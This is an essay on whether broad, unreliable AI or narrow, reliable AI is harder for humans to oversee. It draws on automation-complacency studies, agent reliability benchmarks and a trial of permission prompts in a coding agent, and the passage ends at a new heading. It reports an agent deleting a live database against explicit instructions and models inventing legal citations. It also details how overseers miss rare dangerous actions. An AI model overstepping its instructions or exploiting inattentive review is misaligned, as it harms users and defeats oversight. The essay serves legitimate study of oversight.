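# Whether broad but unreliable AI is more dangerous to oversee than narrow, reliable AI

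## What is being compared and how oversight can fail

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means that a person, the overseer, checks what an AI system produces and can correct or stop it. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires such oversight for high-risk systems, and in many fields it is the last safeguard before an error does harm. How well it works depends on the overseer's skill and time, and on the kind of system being overseen.

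An office worker asks a general assistant to summarise a contract, write a spreadsheet formula and judge whether a rash needs a doctor, and it attempts all three. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses the term general-purpose AI for systems "capable of performing a wide variety of tasks across different contexts". It describes the ability of the leading systems as jagged, meaning that they are excellent at some difficult tasks but poor at some easier ones. The overseer is usually whoever typed the request, who may be well able to check the formula but unable to check the advice about the rash.

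*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes a very different case, a tool used only to check head CT scans for acute haemorrhage, or fresh bleeding. It highlights suspect regions and gives a probability of haemorrhage. A radiologist or emergency clinician reviews the flags and decides on treatment, a senior radiologist audits the decisions, and a clinical safety officer watches for drift, a gradual change in the tool's performance. The tool makes essentially two kinds of mistake, missing a bleed or reporting one that is not there, and the people who check it know what both look like.

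It is not obvious which of these two systems makes its overseer worse at catching errors, or whether that system also lets more harm through.

### Breadth and reliability are separate

Breadth is the range of tasks a system will attempt. Reliability is how rarely a system errs and how consistently it performs when someone repeats the same task or changes it slightly. A system can have either without the other, which gives four combinations.

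| | Unreliable | Reliable |
|---|---|---|
| **Broad** | A general assistant with uneven accuracy | No clear case; the best current models come near it on simple questions |
| **Narrow** | A customer-service chatbot that misstates its company's policy | A scan classifier that seldom errs |

Some narrow systems are also unreliable. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) includes two chatbots with limited jobs among its cases of failure in use. A New York City government chatbot gave businesses illegal advice. Air Canada's chatbot told a man travelling to a family funeral that he could claim the bereavement discount after his trip, which the airline's policy ruled out, and a tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to pay him damages.

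Broad but unreliable AI and narrow, reliable AI are in opposite corners of the table, so comparing how dangerous they are to oversee means varying both breadth and reliability at once. Suppose radiologists miss a larger share of the scan tool's errors than office workers miss of the assistant's. The radiologists may have stopped looking because the tool errs so rarely, or the sameness of the scans may have dulled their attention. The comparison cannot separate these explanations. A researcher can isolate the effect of reliability by varying the error rate of one narrow system, which is easy in a laboratory. Isolating the effect of breadth is much harder, because it requires matching a broad system and a narrow one on error rate, and a broad system's error rate is difficult to determine.

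### What counts as reliable

Engineers traditionally define reliability as the chance that a system will do its intended job without failing for a stated period under stated conditions. Rabanser and colleagues point out that this assumes an agreed definition of failure, a known distribution of demands and fixed limits on the conditions of use. The scan tool roughly meets all three assumptions. A failure is a wrong reading, the demand is the hospital's stream of head scans, and the conditions are its scanners and patients.

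An agent, meaning AI that chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal, fits the definition badly. It can reach the right result by an unsafe route. It encounters web pages, tools and instructions that nobody listed in advance, and the software around it keeps changing. An error rate such as 10% for a broad system therefore applies only to the mix of tasks it was measured on, and a user with a different mix may see a very different rate.

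The Princeton team measured several kinds of behaviour instead of one probability. They ran 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks for a general assistant that involve web browsing, files and reasoning over several steps. τ-bench simulates airline customer service, including refunds and booking changes, and the team used only the 26 tasks that earlier work had verified as free of grading errors. Each agent attempted every task five times. The team also reworded the instructions, injected faults such as failed calls to outside software, and had each agent rate its own confidence after finishing.

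The study treats average accuracy, consistency, robustness to rewording and predictability of failure as separate properties. The ranges below are from its public scoreboard, Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*.

| Measure | What it captures | How the team computes it | Range across 15 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | How often the agent succeeds | Share of attempts that succeed | 16.7% to 80.0% |
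| Outcome consistency | Whether repeated tries end the same way | Average over tasks of (2p − 1)², where p is the success rate on a task | 0.55 to 0.87 |
| Prompt robustness | Whether rewording does damage | Accuracy on reworded instructions divided by accuracy on the originals, capped at 1 | 0.76 to 0.96 |
| Calibration | Whether stated confidence matches the success rate | 1 minus the average gap between the two | 0.36 to 0.93 |
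| Discrimination | Whether confidence separates successes from failures | Share of success–failure pairs in which the success has the higher confidence | 0.54 to 0.75 |

Two agents can have the same 60% success rate but very different outcome consistency. If one always solves the same 60 tasks in 100 and always fails the other 40, its consistency is 1. If the other has a 60% chance on every task, its consistency is (2 × 0.6 − 1)², or 0.04. An overseer can learn which tasks the first agent fails and check those, but the second is equally likely to fail on any task, so its past failures don't help the overseer choose which to check.

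Consistency is no virtue on its own, though. The least accurate agent on the tracker succeeds 16.7% of the time and still scores 0.80, because it fails so dependably, while an agent with 50.3% accuracy scores 0.55. (A much lower range for this measure, 30% to 75%, is still in circulation. It comes from Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan, in *New Paper*, the blog post that announced the study. The formula at the time gave zero to every task without a unanimous result, and the team has since corrected it.)

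For someone deciding which outputs to check, discrimination matters most, meaning how well an agent's stated confidence separates its correct answers from its wrong ones. It is weak. The most accurate agent on the tracker, at 80.0%, scores 0.54, where 0.5 is chance, so its stated confidence barely helps an overseer choose which answers to check. Calibration has improved noticeably in recent models, but even perfect calibration may not help an overseer find errors. An agent that reports 80% confidence on every task and succeeds on 80% of them is perfectly calibrated, but it reports the same confidence on the tasks it fails as on the ones it gets right.

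Over the 24 months of model releases, accuracy climbed steadily, but overall reliability, measured as the average of consistency, robustness and predictability, rose only a little. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that the structure of the tasks may explain the difference. In a customer-service system like τ-bench's, a reworded request still leads to one of a few valid actions. On the open web, which GAIA uses, it may send the agent on a different search, and the misunderstanding then compounds. They acknowledge that the benchmarks' difficulty or the test procedure could also be responsible.

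Open-ended work may itself reduce reliability, in which case breadth and unreliability would tend to occur together. The evidence for this is thin. It comes from two benchmarks, one of them with 26 tasks, and a single software set-up was used for each. Some of the evidence also counts against the idea, because every agent was overconfident on the structured benchmark, and most agents' stated confidence there was no better than chance at identifying correct answers.

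Newer models score far higher on simple questions, but they are still less likely to answer correctly on every try than on a single try. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 544 questions that most people can answer, grouped into 136 families of four closely related versions. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. Their estimated chance of answering every version in a family correctly, on all four tries at each, averaged 85.8%.

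If a model erred at random on 3% of answers, about 39% of runs of sixteen answers would contain an error. The observed rate for sixteen related answers was about one in seven, so the errors must cluster in particular families of questions. They cluster partly by subject, since visual perception accounts for 73% of wrong answers across all the models, while images appear in 58% of the questions. These figures are not everyday error rates, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one earlier model had failed, but they are the closest available evidence on a system that is both broad and reliable.

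These problems may not matter once accuracy is high enough. For unsupervised work where mistakes have serious consequences, Rabanser and colleagues put that threshold between 99.9% and 99.999%. They also acknowledge that reliability could be improving quickly even though it is improving more slowly than accuracy. A straight line through their results reaches full reliability in about three years, but they doubt progress will be linear because they expect the step from 99% to 99.9% to be as hard as the step from 90% to 99%.

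Rabanser and colleagues argue that moderate reliability may be enough where a person reviews the output before it takes effect, as with a coding assistant. They say an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest can be a useful assistant but an unacceptable autonomous system. Such an agent is useful as an assistant only if the reviewer catches its failures, and they did not measure how well reviewers do this.

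### Complacency and automation bias

For decades, psychologists have studied how people oversee automated systems, largely in aviation, and they distinguish two ways an overseer can fail. Complacency is monitoring a system less than its risk of failure warrants. Automation bias is giving the system's advice, or its lack of a warning, more weight than the other available evidence supports.

A radiologist is complacent if, after seeing the scan tool perform well for months, they barely glance at the scans it leaves unmarked. A colleague shows automation bias if they study an unmarked scan, notice a faint shadow, and dismiss it because the tool gave a low probability. Both lead to an error of omission, in which the system raises no alarm and the overseer fails to act on a real problem. An error of commission occurs when the overseer follows the system's wrong advice, such as by treating a patient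 for a bleed that the images do not support.

General assistants also lead users into both kinds of error. If a contract summary leaves out the penalty clause, a user who relies on it may miss the clause, which is an error of omission. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) describes a clear error of commission, in which lawyers filed a court brief citing six cases that a language model had invented.

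*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) is the standard review of the older research. They found that complacency arises when people do several things at once and manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. It affects both experts and novices, and simple practice does not overcome it. Automation bias leads to errors of omission and commission in both individuals and teams, and neither training nor instructions prevent it.

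Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that automation complacency and automation bias overlap, with attention central to both. Real cases are therefore harder to tell apart than the definitions suggest. When a radiologist misses a bleed on a scan that the AI did not flag, an outsider often cannot tell whether she looked too briefly or saw something and deferred to the AI.

That review predates general assistants. For language models, Ibrahim and colleagues prefer the term overreliance, which they define as the behaviour of accepting a wrong output or handing over a decision that one should have kept. Trust is a state of mind and may not match behaviour. Someone may distrust an assistant and still paste in its answer because the deadline is an hour away.

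They also suggest that generality itself causes harm by fostering an "illusion of universal competence" that hides the subjects on which a model is weak. This matters here because it would be an effect of breadth, not of the error rate. However, they base the claim on argument rather than on an experiment that varied breadth.

### Three meanings of "more dangerous to oversee"

The phrase can mean that the overseer catches a smaller share of the system's errors. Complacency and automation bias both lower this share, called the catch rate. According to Gaube and colleagues, detecting errors depends on how detectable the errors are, how capable the overseer is of identifying them, and whether the available interventions work. A low catch rate can result from a problem with any of these, but it doesn't measure how many errors there were to catch.

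The phrase can also mean that more harm gets past the overseer. Gaube and colleagues define effective oversight in these terms, by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. For a single output the quantity is a product:

expected uncaught harm = error rate × (1 − catch rate) × loss per error

The residual error is the share of outputs that are wrong and pass the overseer, which equals the error rate times one minus the catch rate. Rabanser and colleagues score the safety of agents similarly, using the probability of a violation times its expected severity. The formula here accounts for a person who can catch an error before it causes a loss.

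Finally, the phrase can mean that adequate checking costs more. An overseer can often catch more problems if the organisation pays for a second reader, or for an hour of checking instead of a minute. A system is dangerous in this sense when nobody will pay for the checking it needs, which leaves the overseer responsible for preventing harm without any real means of doing so.

These meanings can rank the same two systems differently. The numbers below are invented for illustration.

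| | Broad system | Narrow system |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Error rate | 10% | 0.5% |
| Errors | 100 | 5 |
| Catch rate | 70% | 20% |
| Errors caught | 70 | 1 |
| Errors that pass | 30 | 4 |

The broad system's overseer misses 30 errors and the narrow system's misses 4, even though the narrow system's overseer catches a much smaller share, missing four in five. The narrow system does more harm only if its uncaught errors are, on average, more than 7.5 times as harmful as the broad system's.

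A narrow system's errors may each do more harm than a broad system's. A missed haemorrhage can kill, unlike most bad spreadsheet formulas. But broad systems make serious mistakes too. Rabanser and colleagues cite a Replit coding agent that deleted a live production database against explicit instructions. They also imagine two file-management agents with the same 80% accuracy, one of which errs by putting documents in the wrong folder and the other by permanently deleting them. The harm per error depends at least as much on what a system has permission to do as on how many subjects it covers.

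Inattention has a limited effect in this example. The narrow system makes only 5 errors, so even an overseer who caught none of them would let through far fewer than the broad system's 30. The same is true whenever the narrow system's error rate (here 0.5%) is below the broad system's residual error rate (here 3%). When the error rates are closer, complacency can make the narrow system pass more errors than the broad one. If the narrow system were wrong 4% of the time, with the same catch rate of 20%, it would pass 32 errors in 1,000, slightly more than the broad system's 30.

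The formula omits the errors overseers add by overruling correct outputs. It also gives a figure per output, so a general assistant that people consult a hundred times a day can do more total harm than a scanner with the same figure.

Which system takes less work to oversee depends on the goal. The broad system's overseer finds about one error per 14 outputs, while the narrow system's overseer reads all 1,000 to find one, so each catch takes far more reading with the narrow system. But if the goal is to let no more than 4 errors through, the narrow system already meets that limit, while the broad system's overseer would have to raise the catch rate from 70% to 96%.

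## Why people miss rare errors and disregard aids that err often

Experiments suggest that ordinary, motivated people can catch as few as 20% of errors, the invented figure for the narrow system above, when errors are rare and other work competes for their attention. When errors are frequent, people instead start to ignore the system even when it is right.

### How attention drifts away from a dependable system

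Bainbridge (1983) observed in *Ironies of Automation* that engineers of process plants and flight decks automate the tasks they can specify and leave the operator with the rest, which often means watching the automatic system and stepping in when it fails. Bainbridge cited vigilance research in which even highly motivated people could not keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happened.

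An alarm can alert operators to rare errors, but somebody still has to notice when the alarm stops working, and operators do not closely watch equipment that has worked acceptably for a long time. Some plants make operators log the readings, but Bainbridge observed that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

A more serious difficulty is that a company installs a computer because it does the job better than the operator, and then expects the operator to check it. If the computer takes more factors into account than a person can, and works faster, the operator can't follow its reasoning in real time and can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". Operators who only watch also lose the skill to take over. Three decades later, *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* concluded that technology had become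 faster and more reliable but the ironies remained.

An operator can look closely at only one display at a time, and some manual tasks go wrong within seconds if nobody attends to them. An automated gauge doesn't need such constant attention. After repeatedly checking it and finding nothing wrong, the operator gradually looks at it less often and spends the time on the manual tasks. Eventually a fault appears and disappears between two checks, and the operator misses it.

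People are much less likely to see a brief fault if they look less often. Suppose a fault is visible for ten seconds and someone glances at random, on average every g seconds. Their chance of seeing the fault is 1 − e^(−10/g). This is 86% if they look every 5 seconds on average, 39% if they look every 20 seconds, and 15% if they look once a minute.

Eye-tracking studies support this account. Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues (2019) reviewed several in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* and found that operators who missed automation failures had looked less at the part of the screen showing the automated process. Two research teams moved the automated display to the centre of the screen, but it made no difference. Where people look therefore seems to matter less than which task they are attending to.

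Sato, Inman and colleagues (2023) combined three experiments in *A Meta-Analytic Approach to Investigating the Relationship Between Human-Automation Trust and Attention Allocation* and found that people who trusted an automated system's performance more looked at it less often. Trust in how the system works and trust in what its designers intended had no such relationship with how often people looked.

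Missing an error can increase trust. In *Near-Perfect Automation* (Sibley, Devlin and colleagues, 2021), 73 people monitored three automated search feeds for 40 minutes. The automation made two errors, one missed target and one false alarm. Only 34% of participants caught the miss, while 67% caught the false alarm. Trust fell among those who noticed the failures and rose among those who didn't. Someone who misses an error still sees a perfect record, so they have even less reason to check next time.

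These behaviors may be rational. If a system almost never fails, time spent watching it is mostly wasted, and Merritt and colleagues note that attending to the manual tasks may be the sensible choice. A missed error therefore does not by itself prove complacency. Economic models can address whether paying people to watch more closely would work.

### Steady reliability and the flight simulator

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) tested the effect of automation reliability with 40 people using a flight simulation on a personal computer. Participants tracked a moving target and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored the aircraft's systems. They also had to catch any malfunctions the routine missed. Over four half-hour sessions, the routine's reliability stayed high for some participants, stayed low for others,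 and alternated between low and high every ten minutes for the rest.

After about 20 minutes, people using automation with constant reliability detected substantially fewer of its failures than people using automation with alternating reliability. The researchers described this as the first evidence that complacency harms performance.

*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) gives figures for an earlier run with 24 people. Each ten-minute block had 16 malfunctions. At the high level the routine caught 14 (87.5%) and left 2 for the participant. At the low level it caught 9 (56.25%) and left 7. When the routine missed a fault, a green "OK" light stayed on, so the only sign of trouble was an off-centre pointer. The fault cleared after ten seconds whether or not anyone had noticed it.

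After the fourth block, people whose routine alternated in reliability were catching more than 80% of its failures. Detection stayed low among people whose routine had constant reliability. For the final 20 minutes, the researchers switched the routine off to simulate a catastrophic failure. The constant-reliability group then improved but never reached the other group's level.

People monitored poorly whether the routine's constant level was high (missing 2 faults in 16) or low (missing 7). There was no significant difference between the two, which the researchers found somewhat surprising. The number of failures can't explain the alternating group's advantage. Over any two consecutive blocks, that group had 9 failures to catch, more than the 4 at the constant high level but fewer than the 14 at the constant low level.

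The researchers' explanation is that people form a view of a device when they first use it and stop revising that view if the device keeps behaving the same way. If its reliability changes, they keep reassessing it. On this account, consistent behavior makes people less attentive even when the system is not very good.

The evidence that the level of reliability does not matter is weaker than the evidence on constancy. If the groups were equal in size, only six people in the earlier run experienced each constant level, which is too few to rule out a moderate difference. Merritt and colleagues cite a 1993 experiment by May and others in which people detected more failures when reliability was lower, although they still did worse than people who monitored without automation. The 1992 instructions may also have contributed to the results. The researchers told participants to focus on the tracking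 and fuel tasks because the monitoring was automated, but also to supervise the automation.

Both reliability levels in these experiments were also far below what anyone would accept in a cockpit. Bailey (2004), in *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity*, ran two studies with more realistic levels, again with a flight task to do by hand. Bailey and Scerbo (2007) later published them as a journal article, *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems*. High reliability severely impaired monitoring, and performance with highly reliable systems kept declining as people gained experience with them. Participants who reported more trust in the automation monitored it less well. The level of reliability therefore seems to matter once errors become very rare, even if it made little difference between 56% and 87.5%.

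One of Bailey's studies tested whether people could detect a single failure over three sessions. In 1996, Molloy and Parasuraman had found that people were less likely to catch a single failure late in a session than early. A single failure is the realistic case for anyone deploying AI, since a good narrow tool may make its first serious error after weeks of correct output. Bailey also found that the complexity of the monitoring was among the strongest influences on performance. People did worse when checking took more thought, and the gap grew with experience. This suggests that complacency could be a bigger problem with a system whose output is hard to check than with a simple one that has the same error rate, though both of Bailey's systems were aviation displays.

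In the 1993 experiments, this effect disappeared when monitoring was the participants' only task. They then detected failures very efficiently, regardless of how reliable the automation was or whether its reliability changed. A senior radiologist whose only task is to audit scans may therefore be much less prone to complacency than an emergency clinician who glances at the same tool's output while treating patients.

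This seems to contradict Bainbridge, who held that nobody can watch a display for long when little happens on it. The difference is probably how often the automation fails. In the simulator runs that Parasuraman and Bahri's team described, the routine failed between two and seven times every ten minutes. Sibley and colleagues' participants had only three feeds to watch, and most of them still missed a target that the automation had missed. Removing other work helps when errors come every few minutes, but it may not be enough when they come once an hour.

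It is tempting to conclude that a general assistant, whose accuracy goes up and down, would keep its users alert. The alternating group does point that way. But those participants saw one function get visibly better and worse every ten minutes, with several failures in each block to remind them. A person who asks an assistant for a recipe, a translation and some tax advice may never find out which of the three was wrong. (Foroughi, Sibley and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Automation Failures in a Simulated Supervisory Control Environment*, came closer to this situation with several displays that differed in reliability.)

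### Rare targets

In the flight simulator, a fault disappeared after ten seconds, but a contract summary or a scan stays on the screen for as long as the reader wants. Research on visual search suggests that people miss rare things even when they can keep looking.

In 2005 Wolfe and colleagues had people search images for a target and varied how often it appeared. When they cut the frequency from 50% to 1%, the share of targets that people missed rose from 7% to 30%. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025) lists the settings in which researchers have since found the same effect, including driving hazards, baggage images, mammograms and skin lesions. According to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026), trained radiologists and US airport screeners are susceptible to it too.

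The clearest evidence about experts comes from a study by Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* reports that mammographers missed 30% of cancers when the cases came up at ordinary clinical frequency, but only 12% of the same cancers when cancer was common among the images. Because the cancers were the same, the difference came from what the readers expected to find.

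Two changes in behaviour seem to make people miss rare targets. Cox (2026) explains in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* that when targets are rare, people demand stronger evidence before they report one, and they give up sooner on images where they have found nothing. The stricter standard reduces both false alarms and correct detections.

This kind of shift is hard to reverse without causing other errors. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven remedies that Wolfe's group later tried, including pairing searchers, forcing people to respond more slowly and adding common targets alongside the rare ones. Only bursts of trials with frequent targets and feedback on each answer raised detection of rare targets, but people then also reported more targets that were not there. They had apparently become more willing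 to report a target without getting better at distinguishing images that had one from images that did not.

Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, disputed how much of this is a failure to see. Their participants got into a rhythm of answering "no" and often pressed the key before they could stop themselves, even when they knew a target was there. When allowed to correct their last answer, participants caught many of their own mistakes. The finding suggests an easy improvement for some oversight jobs, such as a short delay in which a reviewer can take back an approval. Hasty responses probably don't explain all of the mammography result, since reading a mammogram is slower than pressing a key for each of hundreds of simple images.

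Overseeing an AI resembles Wolfe's search task, with the AI's errors as the targets and its error rate as the target frequency. The analogy is imperfect because Wolfe's participants searched without an AI, but it fits the case of a person reading many outputs to find an occasional mistake. Wolfe's figures also support the earlier point that a low catch rate can coexist with little uncaught harm. At 50% frequency, people missed 7% of targets, or 35 per 1,000 images. At 1% frequency, they missed 30%, but that amounts to only 3 per 1,000 images.

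A broad AI may make many kinds of error, and overseers may miss the individually rare ones even if errors are common overall. *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes Mitroff and Biggs's analysis of data from a game in which players search luggage for 78 kinds of illegal item. Players spotted 92% of items whose kind appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of items from the 30 kinds that each appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Detection depended on how often the particular item appeared, and Mitroff notes that any one sign of breast cancer is likewise much rarer than breast cancer as a whole.

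A head-scan tool makes two kinds of mistake, so its overseers can learn both. Suppose a general assistant is wrong 10% of the time, and its errors are spread evenly over 100 kinds, such as an invented citation, a wrong unit or a missed clause. Each kind then appears in 0.1% of outputs, which is below the frequency at which the players did so badly. The overseer would see errors often but be unfamiliar with most kinds. As far as the evidence here shows, no experiment has tested this on AI output, and a careful reader may well notice a false sentence without having seen that kind of error before. Still, a system with a high error rate could in this way make its overseers prone to missing unfamiliar errors, a weakness usually associated with low error rates.

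### False alarms and disuse

Bainbridge considered deliberately making errors more frequent so that operators would keep watching for them, but rejected the idea because operators would no longer trust the system. She cited a study by Ephrath in which operators performed worse with a computer aid than without it. They made all the decisions themselves anyway, and checking the computer only added to their work. She also knew of a plant where night-shift operators switched the process to manual control unless managers were present, though she attributed this to how much the operators valued skill, not to faults in the automation.

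Parasuraman and Riley (1997) named the two opposite failures "misuse" and "disuse", terms that researchers still use. Misuse is relying too much on automation, including through complacency and automation bias. Disuse is neglecting automation that would have helped.

False alarms are a common cause of disuse, and they are hard to avoid when problems are rare. Suppose 1% of cases contain a problem, and an aid detects 90% of those problems but also flags 5% of the harmless cases. In 1,000 cases, it correctly flags 9 of the 10 problems and wrongly flags about 50 of the 990 harmless cases. A person who answers its alarms finds a real problem only about 15% of the time, even though the aid is right on almost 95% of all cases.

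People adjust quite precisely to how often an aid is right. Schuler (2024), in *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, pooled earlier experiments to see how often people obeyed an aid blindly and how often they checked it against other information. As a larger share of an aid's alarms proved true, people obeyed the alarms blindly more often and checked them less. They did the same with its silences as more of those proved correct. Checking seemed to respond more strongly to errors in silences (slope −0.90) than to errors in alarms (−0.52), but the difference was only marginally significant.

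So people do take reliability into account, and much of what looks like a bias is an adjustment in the right direction, though they may adjust by the wrong amount. *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection* compared people who used an aid with mathematical models of how well they could have combined its advice with their own judgement. The aid had a sensitivity of d′ = 3, which corresponds to being right about 93% of the time if it errs equally in both directions, and it displayed how certain its advice was. Even so, the people using it performed close to the level of the least efficient model, and they used its advice less well than people working in pairs used each other's.

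Wickens and Dixon estimated in 2007 that people do better without an aid when its reliability is below about 70%, where reliability means the share of all cases that the aid judges correctly. They collected 35 comparisons between people working with an imperfect aid and people working without one. They scored each comparison from −2 to 2 according to whether the aid had helped or harmed significantly, then fitted a straight line through the scores. The line crossed zero at 70% reliability.

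In *Separation Management*, Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012) repeated the exercise for the US Federal Aviation Administration, which wanted to know whether a tool that predicts conflicts between aircraft was accurate enough to give to more controllers. They dropped studies without a proper comparison group, added three others, and measured the size of each effect instead of its statistical significance.

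| | Wickens and Dixon | Rein and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Studies | 16 | 12 |
| Comparisons | 35 | 34 |
| Outcome | Significance score, −2 to 2 | Effect size (Cohen's d) |
| Point where the aid neither helps nor harms | 70% | 65% |
| 95% confidence interval | 63% to 77% | 39% to 72% |

The two estimates are close, but the second analysis makes the threshold look much less certain. Its confidence interval for the threshold runs from 39% to 72%, and reliability explained only about a quarter of the variation in how much the aids helped. Two of the 12 studies found that an aid did harm, and both came from one research group using very similar tasks. Without those two studies, there would be no threshold to estimate.

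The percentage also depends on what one counts. When Rein and colleagues gave the aircraft tool credit for every pair of aircraft it had correctly left alone, it scored well above the threshold. When they gave no credit for these pairs, it scored below the bottom of the confidence interval. The same problem affects any aid that looks for rare events. If problems occur in 1% of cases, a useless alarm that never sounds is still right 99% of the time.

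The kind of error may matter as well as the number. In one of the studies Rein and colleagues reanalysed, students did an aircraft-flight task with an aid that was right 60% of the time. One version caught every event but raised a false alarm on 80% of the non-events, and students using it scored more than two standard deviations below students without an aid on the measured tasks. The other version never raised a false alarm but missed 80% of events, and its effects were mixed. This suggests that false alarms do more harm than misses, but *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* found in another set of experiments that an alert with four false alarms for every miss improved both accuracy and performance on a second task. Across all their studies, Rein and colleagues found no dependable relationship between the share of alarms that were true and how much an aid helped.

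The 70% figure is therefore weak support for any rule about AI. It also comes from aids that detect events, used by people who had all the raw information and could do the task themselves. A user who asks an assistant about a rash lacks both the information and the ability. The research still supports the more modest claim that an error-prone AI system does not necessarily keep its overseer usefully alert. Some overseers do the work twice, which is slow, and others dismiss the output, including the correct parts.

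### An agent that looks safe one prompt at a time

A coding agent can create both problems at once. Claude Code, made by the AI company Anthropic, edits files and runs commands on a user's computer. In manual mode, it shows a permission prompt before an action so the user can approve or refuse it.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a trial of how well people notice a dangerous command in a permission prompt. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers knew that they were being evaluated in a coding study, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command. Approving the prompt did not run that command, because only the displayed text had changed.

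The testers caught 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. An automated check that Anthropic ran on the same commands blocked 89%. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The decline fits the attention experiments well. After a long run of harmless prompts, approval becomes a habit, and people treat the rare dangerous prompt like the rest. But the decline is the smaller part of the failure, because testers let through about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session, before a long run of prompts could have dulled their attention. They may have brought the habit from other software, failed to recognise the danger, or not cared much about a computer that was not theirs. The trial can't separate these explanations, because every tester saw just one dangerous command, and there was no comparison group that saw many.

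Anthropic's real users are similarly willing to approve actions, accepting 97% of permission prompts. That rate doesn't prove they are careless, since a perfect overseer would approve 99% of prompts if 99% were safe. It is more telling that many users have removed the prompts. Anthropic reports that 62% have turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions begin with the checks off. Users can't refuse an action in advance if it no longer produces a prompt.

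However, users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval. The users and the system are the same in both cases, so general trust in Claude Code can't explain the gap. A plan gives users an occasion to stop and think, whereas prompts can arrive by the dozen in the middle of other work. But the two rejection rates don't measure the same thing. Users may reject a safe plan because they prefer a different approach, and plans may be wrong more often than individual commands.

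When comparing broad and narrow systems, it matters that an agent can be unreliable over a whole task and still look dependable at each prompt. Suppose one command in 1,000 is dangerous and a session involves 100 commands. The chance of at least one dangerous command in a session is 1 − 0.999^100, or about 9.5%, which most companies would consider alarming. But the user approving the commands sees 999 harmless prompts for every harmful one. If that user did as well as Anthropic's testers, they would approve about 86% of the dangerous commands.

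The overseer of the broad agent is then in the position that was supposed to be typical of people overseeing narrow, reliable tools. A permission prompt is also a kind of alarm, and nearly all of these alarms are false. An overseer who clicks through them shows both complacency towards the agent and disuse of the warning system around it. Breadth contributes because it creates more separate actions that somebody has to approve, although a narrow agent that asked permission as often would presumably have the same effect.

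The 13.6% figure is a weak general estimate of how well people oversee agents. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, with no project of their own to lose, and each saw only one planted command. The company was testing its own product and published the result to explain why it was replacing manual approval with an automated check. The testers who reached 50 prompts may also have differed from those who saw the command early, for instance by working faster. Sampling error matters less, at about two percentage points either way.

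Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. Its trial did not test reviews in which a person knows in advance that a particular command matters. The 39% rejection rate for plans is some reason to expect that people would look harder in such reviews, but it does not show how many dangerous commands they would catch.

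## Why checking effort falls as accuracy rises

People miss a dependable system's errors partly because their attention fades, but even an overseer with perfect attention and no biases would check less as the system improved. Suppose a check takes five minutes and finds any error, and an uncaught error takes the overseer two hours to repair. If the system is wrong 10% of the time, a check saves an average of 12 minutes of repairs and is worth doing. At a 1% error rate, it saves just over one minute, so a sensible overseer skips it.

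The break-even error rate in this example is about 4.2%. If the system improves from 5% errors to 4%, the overseer stops checking, and the rate of uncaught errors rises from zero to 4%. Economists have studied when this can happen and whether an employer can pay people enough to prevent it.

### AI quality and human effort as substitutes

*The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) models a firm whose worker and AI both look for the best of several projects. The AI identifies it with probability E, and the worker with probability e, which depends on how much effort they choose to make. If the AI has already found the best project, the worker's effort adds nothing, so the worker has less reason to try as E rises, making AI quality and human effort substitutes.

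Suppose the worker and the firm want the same project, finding it is worth 0.8 to the worker, and effort e reduces the worker's payoff by e²/2. The worker then chooses e = 0.8 × (1 − E), where E is the AI's success rate. Without an AI, the worker finds the best project 80% of the time. With an AI that finds it half the time, the worker's own success rate drops to 40%, and the chance that at least one of them finds it is only 70% (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4). The firm does better with the AI only if the AI succeeds more than 75% of the time.

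A better AI always benefits the firm if the worker's effort responds only weakly to the improvement, or if the worker's preferences are so far from the firm's that the worker's effort was of little use. Athey and colleagues show that in other cases the firm may prefer an AI that is less reliable than it could be.

Having the final say also affects effort. Suppose the worker gets only half as much from the firm's favourite project, which the AI recommends, as from their own favourite. With an AI that succeeds 80% of the time, and the other numbers as before, the worker's effort is 0.48 if they have the final say and 0.16 if the AI can overrule them. In an interview for Stanford HAI's *When the Best AI Isn't Necessarily the Best AI* (2020), Athey said that a firm might therefore leave people in charge even where the AI would decide better. But the difference disappears when the worker is equally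 happy with the AI's choice, so the power to overrule the AI would not make an overseer who only wants the right answer work harder.

In the basic version of this model, the AI either finds the best project or returns nothing. It never gives wrong advice, so the worker is a second searcher rather than a checker.

### When a better AI makes a worse team

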